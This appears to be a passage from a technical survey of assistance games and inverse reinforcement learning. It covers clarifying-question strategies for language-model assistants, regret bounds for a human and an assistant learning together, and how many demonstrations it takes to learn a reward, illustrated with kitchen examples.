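Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the same approach could train language models. Chat messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of what the user wants. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation rather than on how good a single answer looks.

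*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of game but does no training. They argue that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle goals and conversations in natural language. Their system, REVOIR, keeps a short list of guesses about what the user wants, five in one of its experiments. A language model writes the guesses, scores how well each fits the conversation, and can replace them after each message. REVOIR also uses a fixed model of the user. It simulates her answer to a possible question, updates the scores, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of asking.

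Suppose a user asks for lunch and is equally likely to want soup or a sandwich. The right dish is worth 1, and a question and its answer together subtract 0.2. Guessing is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 0.8, so the system should ask. If the user can reject a wrong dish and get the other one, losing only 0.1, guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the system should guess. REVOIR made this kind of adjustment when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on ambiguous factual questions. When users could correct its answers, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, while the other methods tested needed more.

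In a simulated household, where the user has unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences when it had other users' preferences as examples. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Language models played the users in both tests, so REVOIR, unlike AssistanceZero, has not been tested with real people. It also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

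Another approach avoids inferring goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a writing and coding assistant that completes text only as long as the continuation is predictable, then leaves the next real decision to the user. It needs no set of possible goals, so the size of that set doesn't matter. This help is enough in the two-dish kitchen, where the robot can supply the shared ingredients, but it would be much less useful to someone choosing between dishes with no ingredients in common.

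## Guarantees for a human and an assistant who learn by repeated play

Nobody has proved how close a learned assistant such as AssistanceZero comes to the best joint policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for a simpler game, in which a human and an assistant learn by playing many short rounds. Each round has the same three steps.

1. The human sees her preference for the round, θ, and takes an action.
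2. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on θ and both actions.

The preference may change arbitrarily from round to round, as long as the players' actions don't affect it. The human knows both θ and the reward function, so after each round she can work out what any other pair of actions would have earned. The assistant learns only what its own response earned.

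### What assistance regret measures

In this game, the human's policy gives an action for each preference, and the assistant's policy gives a response to each human action. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players with the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight by someone who knows all the preferences that came up. Over T rounds, the α-approximate assistance regret is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward the players earned).

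If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. With α = 1, the players would eventually do as well as the best fixed pair. The algorithms in the paper use α = 1 − 1/e, so they guarantee only about 63.2% of that pair's reward in the long run.

Suppose the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds and the players earned 600. Their exact regret is 300, but their approximate regret is 569 − 600 = −31, which meets the standard. In some games, an assistant can meet the standard without learning anything about the human. For example, if one response satisfies two thirds of the preferences that come up, an assistant that always gives that response exceeds the benchmark.

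### An assistant policy as a set of pairs

With N preferences, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, there are M_H^N × M_A^M_H joint policies, or about 268 million for ten recipes and four actions per player.

As in the modified Bellman update, only the assistant's policies need to be counted, because the human can work out her best actions once the assistant's responses are fixed. The example has 4⁴ = 256 assistant policies. This number still grows exponentially with the number of human actions, reaching about 10²⁶ with 20 actions per player.

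To search this space quickly, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat an assistant policy as a set of pairs, exactly one for each human action, matching the action with the assistant's response. For a given preference, the set is worth as much as its best pair, because the human will use that pair. Adding a pair helps only if it beats every pair already in the set, so it never adds more to a set than it would to one of its subsets. Mathematicians call this kind of diminishing returns submodularity.

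For example, suppose the human has one of six equally likely preferences and can choose between two signals, neither of which directly affects the reward. The assistant has three possible responses.

| Response | Preferences it satisfies |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

A alone satisfies three preferences, but if one signal already means C, making the other mean A adds only preference 1. A greedy planner, which adds whatever helps most at each step, starts with C and then adds A or B, satisfying five of the six preferences. The best policy uses A and B and satisfies all six.

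When the signals are interchangeable, as they are here, greedy choice always achieves at least 63.2% of the best value. It can fall below that when the human's action also affects the result. Suppose that in the kitchen the human either waits or adds tomatoes, and the robot then finishes either soup or a sandwich. Tomatoes spoil a sandwich, but if she waits, the robot can make either dish. A greedy planner might first decide that the robot will make soup when she waits. She then can't get a sandwich by adding tomatoes either, so the policy works only for soup. The best policy makes a sandwich when she waits and soup when she adds tomatoes.

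### Planning with weights

The paper's non-greedy algorithm adapts a method by Salem and colleagues (2024) that assigns weights to the pairs and adjusts them gradually. The imaginary meta-player, who chooses both policies, does the following in each round.

1. For each human action, draw one response at random according to the current weights. The weights for each action add up to 1.
2. Pair this assistant policy with the human's best reply to it, and play.
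3. Score the weights against the preference that came up. If rewards are all or nothing, the score is the total weight on pairs that satisfy the preference, capped at 1.
4. Adjust the weights for the next round, favouring those that would have scored well so far.

Rewards between 0 and 1 require an extra calculation. If the possible rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0, the score is 0.6 times the weight on pairs worth at least 0.6, plus 0.4 times the weight on pairs worth 1.

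The score is a concave function of the weights, so the meta-player can't get stuck at a suboptimal point as the greedy planner did. It can move some weight from "soup when she waits" to "soup when she adds tomatoes" and the same amount to "sandwich when she waits." This keeps the score for soup the same and raises the score for a sandwich.

The factor of 63.2% comes from the random draw. In the six-preference game, suppose that both signals have weight one half on A and one half on B. Every preference then has a total weight of 1 and gets the full score. But when the meta-player draws a response for each signal, it draws the same response for both half the time, which satisfies only three preferences. On average, each preference has a 75% chance of being satisfied. If ten signals each put a weight of one tenth on the response a preference needs, the chance that at least one of them draws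 it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%. With n signals of weight 1/n each, this chance falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, as n grows.

The drawing procedure in the paper's appendix does not achieve this. It writes the weights as a mixture of whole policies and picks one. In the example, the mixture could be half "both signals mean A" and half "both signals mean B," and the players would then always satisfy exactly three of the six preferences (50%). The paper cites a method by Chekuri, Vondrák and Zenklusen (2010) that mixes policies one human action at a time. The guarantee holds with that method, so the error seems confined to the pseudocode.

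With the correct draw, the meta-player's approximate regret is at most on the order of M_H × √(T log M_A), and the running time is polynomial in the numbers of preferences, actions and rounds. The number of possible preferences does not appear in the regret bound, but it affects the benchmark, because even the best pair of policies can use M_H actions to separate the preferences into at most M_H groups.

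### Why a fast algorithm cannot promise more

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than 1 − 1/e in every game, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Their proof uses the maximum coverage problem, in which the goal is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible.

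We can turn any such problem into an assistance game. Each element becomes a preference, and each set becomes an assistant response that earns 1 if the set contains the preference and 0 otherwise. The human has k signals, which affect only the assistant's choice of response. The assistant's policy assigns one set to each signal, so it uses at most k sets, and its value is the share of elements those sets cover. The six-preference game above is a coverage problem with k = 2.

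In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover everything from those in which no k sets cover noticeably more than 63.2%. An efficient planner that guaranteed, say, 70% of the optimal value could distinguish them, because it would return a policy worth at least 0.7 in the first case and could not in the second. Such a planner would therefore imply P = NP.

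For learning algorithms the proof needs one more step, because regret measures total reward over many rounds. Suppose that an algorithm had slowly growing regret with α = 0.7. One could run it on preferences drawn at random from the elements, for long enough that its average reward had to be at least 0.683 whenever full coverage was possible. Some policy pair it used would then probably be worth more than 0.675, and one could find it by computing each pair's exact value. Finding such a pair proves that full coverage is possible, because otherwise no pair can be worth more than 0.666 in the hard cases that the proof uses. A run may fail to find one even when full coverage is possible, because the preferences are random. The appendix's argument guarantees only about a 2.6% chance of success per run at α = 0.7, but one can repeat the run as often as necessary.

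Such a test puts the problem in RP, the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast randomized algorithm can answer with no false yeses and a fixed chance of detecting each true yes. A better learning algorithm would therefore imply RP = NP, which few researchers believe. The appendix's formula for the number of rounds multiplies by the gap between α and 1 − 1/e where it should divide, but the corrected number is still polynomial, so the theorem holds.

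The result also explains a limit of exact planning for CIRL games. Even with the modified Bellman update, the number of conditional plans grows exponentially with the number of human actions. A coverage problem can be written as a two-step CIRL game in which the human signals and the robot then picks a set. So unless P = NP, no exact planner can run in polynomial time on every CIRL game, even among games with only two steps.

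In the hard cases, there are more preferences than signals, so the players must decide which differences between preferences are worth communicating. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this problem by requiring each goal to have its own signal, with no loss of reward for sending it.

### A steady human and an adaptable assistant

A real human and assistant have no meta-player to coordinate them. If both keep changing their policies, each learns to work with a policy the other no longer uses. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues solve this by giving the two players different roles.

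The human runs the meta-player's algorithm privately and plays the human half of its output. Her choices never depend on what the assistant does, since she can calculate what every policy would have earned without watching the assistant. The assistant treats her as a changing environment. It keeps a separate learner for each human action, and each learner adjusts its response using the rewards it receives. The learners use Fixed-Share, a standard method that always keeps a little weight on every response so that a learner can return to one it had stopped using.

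The assistant's performance depends on its tracking regret, which compares it with a sequence of policies that may change a limited number of times. The paper's central lemma states that

assistance regret ≤ meta-player's regret + assistant's tracking regret + δT,

where δ is the probability that the human changes policy more often than the limit allows. With δ = 1/T, the last term is just 1.

The human should therefore change policy as rarely as possible. Two modifications to the meta-player's algorithm achieve this. The first, a method by Agarwal and colleagues (2024), redraws the weights only occasionally. The second reuses the same random numbers whenever the human turns weights into a policy, so unchanged weights always give the same policy.

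With these changes, the human switches roughly √T times, ignoring logarithms and the numbers of actions. An assistant whose partner switches p times has a tracking regret of roughly √(T × p). Setting p = √T gives T^(3/4), the growth rate of the final bound. Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, or 3.2% of the number of rounds.

### Agreeing on a code in advance

Most of this regret arises because, after every switch, the assistant has to relearn by trial and error what each action means. The players can avoid this if they agree on a code before the game. When the human's algorithm switches, she stops playing for reward and sends a fixed sequence of actions that means "new policy follows." She then sends the new assistant policy in the code, and the assistant adopts it.

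With four actions per player and a million rounds, the opening sequence takes 20 actions, and naming the policy takes another four because there are 4^4 = 256 policies. The players choose the opening sequence at random, so the chance that it ever occurs by accident in normal play is less than one in a million. The players lose at most 24 rounds of reward per switch, and regret grows roughly as √T instead of T^(3/4).

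Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe √T as optimal up to logarithmic factors, but their proof covers only exact regret. The proof uses a game in which the human has a single action and the assistant must guess which of two almost equally common preferences has come up. Any guessing strategy is right about half the time, and the best fixed policy does only slightly better. Every algorithm therefore earns well over 63.2% of the best reward, so the game gives no lower bound on approximate regret.

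The bounds are also very loose for games of a realistic length. Total reward cannot exceed T, so a regret bound larger than T carries no information. The table shows how large T must be for each bound to drop below T, assuming four actions per player, natural logarithms, and unspecified constants equal to 1.

| Who is learning | Regret grows roughly as | Rounds until the bound is below T |
|---|---|---|
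| Meta-player choosing both policies | √T | 23 |
| Assistant alone, with a human who never changes policy | √T | About 485 |
| Human and assistant with a shared code | √T | About 26 million |
| Human and assistant without a code | T^(3/4) | About 28 billion |

Each of these rounds requires an action from a person. The actual regret could be far smaller than the bound, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report no experiments. They say the bound's dependence on the numbers of actions could be improved. The large gap between the first row and the last two comes from the need to coordinate.

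The second row uses a different benchmark, the best fixed response to the human's own policy. It is probably the most practical of the four, because it requires only that the human have steady habits. However, it gives her no reason to teach, as with the assistants that learn a best response to a fixed human model.

### Preferences that react to the players

All of these guarantees assume that the players' actions do not influence later preferences. The paper shows that they can fail without this assumption.

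Suppose there are three preferences and two signals, and the players earn 1 when the assistant names the right preference. In each round, an adversary who has watched all the previous rounds chooses the preference. After each signal, the assistant can name at most one preference with probability above one half. With only two signals, at least one of the three preferences never gets a probability above one half, and by choosing it the adversary keeps the players' expected reward at one half or less. But in hindsight, a fixed pair of policies that ignored the rarest preference would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds. The exact regret over T rounds is therefore at least T/6, so the average regret per round never falls below 1/6.

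This example does not rule out a 63.2% guarantee, because 63.2% of two thirds is 0.42, which is less than the players earn. The same argument does rule it out when there are at least five preferences and one fewer signal than preferences. With ten preferences and nine signals, 63.2% of the benchmark is 0.569 per round, but the adversary can limit the players to 0.5.

What people want can depend on what they have just had, even though they don't choose their preferences to defeat their assistants. Someone who ate soup yesterday may prefer a sandwich today. The proof no longer covers such a case, but the negative result does not mean that an assistant would do badly in it.

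### How closely this matches CIRL

In a CIRL game θ stays fixed, but here each round is a single step and may bring a new θ, so what the assistant infers about one preference may not help with the next. Over many rounds it learns a convention, such as "tomatoes mean soup." The regret rates therefore do not measure how much behaviour a robot must see to learn a reward. If θ stayed the same for all T rounds, the best joint policy would be a single pair of actions, and once the human settled on hers, the assistant could find the right response from its own rewards without interpreting her action. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list longer interactions under a fixed preference as future work.

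Unlike a CIRL robot, the assistant also sees its reward, though the proof for the version with a shared code never uses these observations. Once the human has spelled out a policy, the assistant follows it. But the code lets her dictate the assistant's behaviour, which goes against CIRL's ban on stating the goal directly.

The human's role is the least realistic part. She has to maintain weights over all the pairs of actions and redraw them from a complicated probability distribution, and the guarantee for the two players together holds only if she follows this algorithm. The assistant can use any learner with a good enough bound on its tracking regret.

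An earlier result by Chan and colleagues requires much less of the human, and the robot never sees the reward. In their game, the human suggests an option in each round and the robot decides which one to take. Suppose she already knows the options' values and suggests the best one more often than any other, though not every time. If the robot always takes her most frequent suggestion so far, its total expected regret stays bounded however long they play. For two options whose rewards differ by 1, the bound is 5 when she is right 80% of the time and about 50 when she is right 60% of the time.

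The same robot can fail if the human is still learning what she likes. If she has bad luck with the better option early on, she may stop suggesting it. The robot then copies her, and neither of them ever tries it again. Chan and colleagues also found that a human who learns poorly can still be a good partner for a robot. A human who repeats an option after a reward and switches after a failure never stops making mistakes if she plays alone. But if the rewards are 0 and 1, the robot can tell from her next suggestion exactly what she received, and with the right robot the pair can match the best learners that see the rewards themselves.

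### Other recent guarantees

*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) studies a related problem in which a receiver acts on a signal from a sender who knows something, without assuming that the two share a reward. For a class of "honest-signaling" games, it proves that if both players use suitable regret-minimizing algorithms, their average play converges to a single outcome in which each type of sender uses its own signal. The proof relies on that outcome being the only possible one. Assistance games often have several equally good conventions, like the two in the kitchen, so the same argument would not work for them.

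*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) also allows the players to have different rewards. It defines the AI's "altruistic regret" as how much less reward its partner gets than it would in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner. When both players receive the same reward, every efficient equilibrium is a best joint policy, so it doesn't matter which one the regret is measured against.

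*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a more pessimistic result for agents that must reach approximate agreement with high probability across many tasks. If the agents have limited computing power, the communication they need can grow exponentially with the size of the task space, the number of tasks and the number of agents. Assistance regret is an easier standard because the assistant only has to respond well, even if it never learns which of several preferences the human had.

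*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which the human learns when to rely on an AI's prediction. In each round she has some confidence that something is true, sees the AI's confidence, makes a yes-or-no decision and then finds out the answer. If she has H possible confidence levels and the AI has B, any learning method must in some cases have regret at least on the order of √(H × B × T) over T rounds, because the right decision may have to be learned separately for each combination of levels.

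The problem becomes easier if the chance of a yes never falls when her confidence or the AI's rises, a condition called perfect alignment. For each of her own confidence levels, she then needs to learn only one threshold for the AI's confidence, above which she should decide yes. The algorithm's regret is at most on the order of √(H × T × log T), however finely the AI reports its confidence. In tests on data from two studies with human participants, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could still do better than one that did not, although the condition held only approximately.

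## How many ordinary demonstrations it takes to learn a reward

The regret bounds for repeated play do not establish how much human behaviour a robot must see to learn a reward. Most results on this come from standard IRL, in which the human gives isolated demonstrations and the robot only watches. The answers range from a handful of observations to billions, depending on what the robot has to learn and what each paper counts as a sample.

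### What there is to learn

Suppose a robot has watched a human make a sandwich every day for a year, although she always had the ingredients for soup as well. Her reward could be 1 for a sandwich and 0.9 for soup, or 1 for a sandwich and −0.5 for soup. A human who never makes mistakes acts identically under both, so watching her make more sandwiches would not help the robot choose between them. But if one day only one unit of bread is left, enough for soup but not for a sandwich, the robot should help her make soup if her reward for it is 0.9, and should not if it is −0.5.

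Even unlimited data may therefore not identify the true reward. Researchers have mostly studied two easier targets. One is the feasible set, which contains every reward function that makes the human's behaviour optimal. The other is a policy that earns about as much as hers under the true reward. A robot that copies her sandwich-making can reach the second target without learning how much she likes soup, but it would need to know that if bread ran low and it had to decide whether to make soup instead.

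A human who makes mistakes can reveal more about her reward than one who does not. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5 and chooses between soup and a sandwich worth 1. She makes soup 38% of the time when it is worth 0.9 and 0.7% of the time when it is worth 0, so about 22 meals are enough to tell these two rewards apart with a 1% chance of error. But the robot has to know β, because her choices depend only on β times the difference in value. A careful human who slightly prefers sandwiches can behave exactly like a careless one who strongly prefers them.

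### Telling two rewards apart

The simplest case has two actions and two candidate rewards that disagree about which action is better. The human picks the better one with probability p, independently each time, and the robot starts from even odds. After n observations, it guesses the reward that makes the action she chose more often the better one. The Chernoff bound, a standard result in statistics, limits its chance of being wrong to

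½ × (2√(p(1 − p)))ⁿ.

At p = 0.6 the number in the outer brackets is about 0.98, so each observation shrinks the bound by only about 2%. At p = 0.9 the number is 0.6, so each observation shrinks the bound by 40%.

| Chance that she picks the better action | Observations for an error of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | No number is enough |
| 0.51 | About 19,600 |
| 0.55 | 779 |
| 0.6 | 192 |
| 0.75 | 28 |
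| 0.9 | 8 |

These numbers are slightly too high. An exact calculation gives 5 observations at p = 0.9 and roughly 130 at p = 0.6. Halving the distance between p and one half still means the robot needs about four times as many observations.

For any two hypotheses, the sum over actions of √(P(a) × Q(a)) replaces 2√(p(1 − p)), where P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to action a. If the hypotheses predict the same behaviour, this sum is 1, the bound stays at one half however many demonstrations the robot sees, and the robot can do no better than guess between them at random.

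Suppose the human in the two-dish kitchen wants the same dish every day, and the robot sees only her first ingredient. If she chooses at random among the suitable ingredients, tomatoes will eventually show that she wants soup, and ten meals bring the error below 1%. But if she always starts with bread, which is an equally good start for either dish, the robot can learn nothing from her first moves. Worse, if it still assumes that she chooses at random, each unit of bread multiplies its odds on a sandwich by 3/2. After ten meals, those odds are 58 to 1, even if she has been making soup all along.

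If every observation separated each pair of rewards as well as in the p = 0.6 example, the number of observations needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a million equally likely candidates would take about 870 observations instead of 192. Such separation is hard to achieve, because some candidates lead to nearly identical behaviour. A builder would take almost all the same actions for two Minecraft houses that differ by one block, so nearly all of those actions are useless for telling the houses apart. How long the robot has to watch depends largely on the most similar pair of candidates.

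### Doing as well as the human

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) seek a policy that performs almost as well as the demonstrator's, rather than trying to recover the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the current state, each between 0 and 1. For driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. The weights are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. The learner knows how the environment responds to actions, and the demonstrator does not have to be optimal.

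The learner averages the discounted total of each feature over the demonstrations, then looks for a policy with nearly the same totals. A policy's value is the weighted sum of its feature totals, so two policies with equal totals are equally good under every choice of weights. The learner never needs to know which weights are the right ones. To come within ε of the demonstrator's value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to see

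m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where each one is a complete run of the task.

For a kitchen with ten recipes, one feature per finished dish and γ = 0.95, the formula gives about 4.8 million meals for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Most of that comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ)² = 400, which allows for features that can be active at every step forever. A meal ends only once, so no feature total can exceed 1, and the same argument then gives about 12,000 meals. That figure still allows for a human who cooks different dishes in unknown proportions, which the robot has to estimate. If she always wants the same dish, watching her finish one meal is enough.

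Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the factor k by limiting the error in each feature total separately instead of the combined error. If the learner can plan exactly, sees long enough demonstrations and has features that fully describe the reward, their bound is

m ≥ 18 / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

With ten features the two bounds are almost the same, since 18 is not much less than 20. With 64 features and the example's other numbers unchanged, the older formula gives 40 million demonstrations and the newer one gives 5.7 million. The reduction comes from a better analysis, and Syed and Schapire believe it applies to the earlier algorithm too.

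Syed and Schapire's algorithm has the advantage that it can outperform the demonstrator. A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature totals also matches her failures, so if it watches a poor cook, it will cook poorly. Syed and Schapire assume that the learner knows the sign of each weight, for example that a finished dish is never bad. Their learner picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights. If some policy improves every feature total at once, say by serving each dish sooner, the learner can adopt it and do better than the demonstrator without learning which features matter most.

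### When the environment is unknown too

A learner that doesn't know how the world responds to actions can misread even perfect behaviour. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) gives an example, adapted here to a kitchen. A human always uses the left burner, which browns the bread 50.1% of the time, while the right one browns it 50% of the time. If she cares only about how the bread turns out, she must like it brown. But if the learner estimates the left burner's rate at 49.9%, it will conclude that she prefers her bread pale. When the burners are similar enough, an arbitrarily small error in the estimate can reverse the inferred preference.

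This can happen whenever the reward depends only on the state. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) deal with it by requiring a margin. Some reward, scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1, must make each of the human's actions better than every alternative by at least β. (This β is a gap in value, unrelated to the β of a Boltzmann-rational human.) When the margin is zero, an arbitrarily small error can change the result, and no finite amount of data guarantees a correct answer.

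With a positive margin, n states and k actions, it is enough to have

m ≥ 64 / (αβ²) × (((n − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²)² × ln(4nk/δ)

samples, where α is the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start. The result is a single reward that makes her policy optimal, which need not be her own. Komanduru and Honorio summarise the growth as n² log(nk). But n states have to share a total probability of 1, so α is at most 1/n and the bound grows at least as fast as n³ log(nk).

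Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a set of two-action problems with n states that are hard to tell apart. They show that any method needs on the order of n log n samples to avoid picking the wrong problem at least half the time. These samples are steps along a single trajectory, although Metelli and colleagues describe the result as a bound on the number of trajectories. For 100 states, the bound is 47 steps, which is less than one visit per state on average.

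The lower and upper bounds are far apart. For a test problem with seven states, seven actions, γ = 0.1 and a margin of about 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 steps, while the upper bound is at least 1.4 billion samples for 95% confidence. In simulations, all five tested methods failed more than half the time when the number of samples was below or close to the lower bound, and some began to improve only well above it.

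Both papers assume that the learner already knows what the human does in every state, so the samples serve only to estimate the environment. The robot in a CIRL game knows the transition rule from the start and needs none of these samples.

### Every reward that fits

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) point out in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that finding one feasible reward is trivial, because a reward of zero always qualifies. Since a 2021 paper by Metelli and others, much of the theory has focused on learning the whole set of feasible rewards, leaving the choice of a single reward for later.

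The set has an explicit form. A reward r is feasible exactly when one can write it as

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a),

where V is any function of the state, E[V(s′)] is its average over the next state, and A(s, a) is zero for actions the human sometimes takes in s and any non-negative number for the others. The V terms move reward around in time. For example, paying 0.3 for putting meat on the counter and taking back 0.3 when the dish is served leaves her behaviour unchanged. The last term penalises the actions she avoids, by an amount that her behaviour does not reveal.

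Suppose a human chooses between a sandwich and soup, each with a reward between −1 and 1, and always picks the option with the higher reward. Seeing the human pick the sandwich once shows only that its reward is at least as high as the soup's. Half of all possible reward pairs fit that observation, and seeing the same choice a thousand more times rules out none of them.

Metelli and colleagues measure accuracy by the worst case. An estimated set is within ε of the true one if every reward in either set has a partner in the other that differs by at most ε for every state and action. A sample is a query to a simulator. The learner names a state, an action and a time step, and gets back a possible next state and an action that the human would take there. For a task of H steps with S states and A actions, whose transition rule stays the same throughout, they prove that any algorithm needs at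 least

(1/512) × H²SA/ε² × (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5)

queries on average in the hardest case. Sampling every combination equally often achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors. If the transition rule changes from step to step, H² becomes H³.

For a kitchen with 100 counter states, four actions and 12 steps, with ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the lower bound is about 250,000 queries and the upper bound about 51 billion. The bounds match only if we ignore constants as well as logarithmic factors, and the constants alone differ by a factor of 4,096.

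Nearly all of these queries go towards learning the transition rule. In an appendix, Metelli and colleagues work out separately how many queries it takes to learn what the human does. The number depends on the probability of the rarest action she ever takes. If that action has probability 0.1 in its state, any algorithm needs at least about 1,100 queries in the hardest case, and uniform sampling needs at most about 22,000. Neither figure depends on ε, because the learner needs to know only which actions she takes, not how often. If she always takes the same action in the same state, observing her action once in each state is enough.

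Some earlier bounds grow more slowly with the number of states, S, because they require accuracy for only one reference reward at a time, whereas the newer standard must hold for every reward in the set at once. The 2021 paper's bound is on the order of γ²SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) queries, and the active-exploration algorithm of Lindner and colleagues needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² interactions. Both are proportional to S, while the newer bound contains S².

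### Learning from recordings

Real demonstrations usually come as recordings, which don't show what the human would do in states she never visited. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, argue that the usual definition of the feasible set is too strict for this setting because it requires the human's policy to be optimal in every state, including those she never reaches. They require only that the policy earn the most reward from the start of the task, so what she would do in those unreached states doesn't matter.

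The learner still doesn't know the consequences of actions nobody took. Suppose the human never uses a microwave. Her avoiding it suggests that she doesn't much want soup if it would produce soup in one step, but not if it is broken. When no recording shows the microwave in use, even infinitely many recordings leave the feasible set undetermined. Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two other sets. The smaller contains the rewards that fit her behavior whatever the microwave does, and the larger contains the rewards that fit it for at least one thing the microwave might do.

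The smaller set is never empty because, as they note, one can always assign 0 to the human's actions and −1 to everything else. A robot with this reward would only imitate her and would be no help when the bread runs low. They also give a negative result for recordings of a single demonstrator who never varies her actions, since such recordings contain no alternatives.

Zhao and colleagues show that recordings are enough for a learner if they cover the right part of the task. The number of recorded episodes their algorithm needs is polynomial in the size of the problem and in a coverage ratio, which compares how often the policy of interest reaches each situation with how often the recordings do. They prove a lower bound close to this number and conclude that IRL is in some sense not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning.

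The algorithm is deliberately pessimistic, so its estimated reward never exceeds the true reward. Suppose the estimate is also accurate for the situations that some nearly optimal policy visits. That policy then has a high estimated reward, and the robot chooses a policy whose estimated reward is at least as high. Because the estimate is never too high, the chosen policy's true reward is at least as high as its estimated reward. If the estimate had been too high for the microwave, the robot could have gone straight to it.

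How many recordings does it take to see everything the human does? *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) contains a short derivation. Let p be the chance that one demonstration passes through the rarest state that she ever visits. All N demonstrations miss a given state with probability at most (1 − p)^N. Adding this up over S states and requiring a total of at most δ gives

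N ≥ ln(S/δ) / p.

With 100 states, the rarest of which turns up in one meal out of 50, about 380 meals are enough for 95% confidence. If the rarest state turns up in one meal out of 1,000, the number is 7,600. That many meals are enough for a robot that knows the environment and watches a human with fixed habits to learn the feasible set, as Lazzati and colleagues define it. Rare situations account for almost all of these meals, because the robot has to wait for each one to come up unless the human chooses to show it.

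### Very large problems

Learning the feasible set becomes impractical when there are too many states to visit. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) proves that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of states, even when the human always takes the same action in the same state and the learner can query a simulator anywhere. This holds even in a "linear MDP", where a list of known features determines both the rewards and the transitions. That structure makes ordinary reinforcement learning practical in huge state spaces, but it does not help here because a human can act differently in states with similar features, and the action in each state affects which rewards are feasible.

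Checking whether one given reward fits the human's behavior takes far fewer demonstrations than finding every reward that does. The robot estimates the human's value under the candidate reward by averaging over her demonstrations, then compares it with the best attainable value, which it can compute by planning, without more human data. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the same kind of bound that Abbeel and Ng used shows that 185 demonstrations are enough to estimate the human's value to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states. Checking a thousand candidates using one shared set of demonstrations takes about 530 demonstrations in total.

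*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves a related result for single-step problems, in which a learner sees questions with correct answers and must answer new ones. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, each of which specifies which answers are correct. For the 10⁴⁰⁰ houses in the Minecraft game, that logarithm is only about 921, although building a house takes many steps.

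The result holds however the demonstrator picks among several correct answers. The paper shows that choosing the hypothesis with the highest likelihood can fail in this setting. For example, a robot that assumed random choice became confident of the wrong dish because the demonstrator habitually started with bread.

### Imperfect and multiple demonstrators

The standard definition of the feasible set treats every action the human takes as optimal, so it suits only a perfect demonstrator. A Boltzmann-rational human eventually tries every action. Taken literally, the definition would then keep only rewards under which all her actions are equally good, and would exclude the true one. More data would make this worse because it would include more of her mistakes.

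One remedy, used in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), is to assume that each of several people falls short of the best possible value by at most a known amount. A reward is feasible if it is consistent with all of these limits. Suppose one person always picks the sandwich over soup, another always picks soup, and each loses at most 0.2 by doing so. The values of the two dishes must then be within 0.2 of each other, which leaves 19% of all possible pairs of rewards. A single perfect demonstrator who picks the sandwich leaves 50%. The two imperfect people therefore narrow the set more, although the robot still cannot tell which dish is better.

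If a stated limit on the human's loss is too low, the learner can permanently rule out the true reward. This happens if soup is really 0.5 worse than a sandwich but the learner believes that the soup-maker loses at most 0.2. The paper assumes that this does not happen. A Boltzmann-rational human choosing once between two dishes loses at most ln(2)/β on average, or 0.14 at β = 5, so one can derive a limit if β is known.

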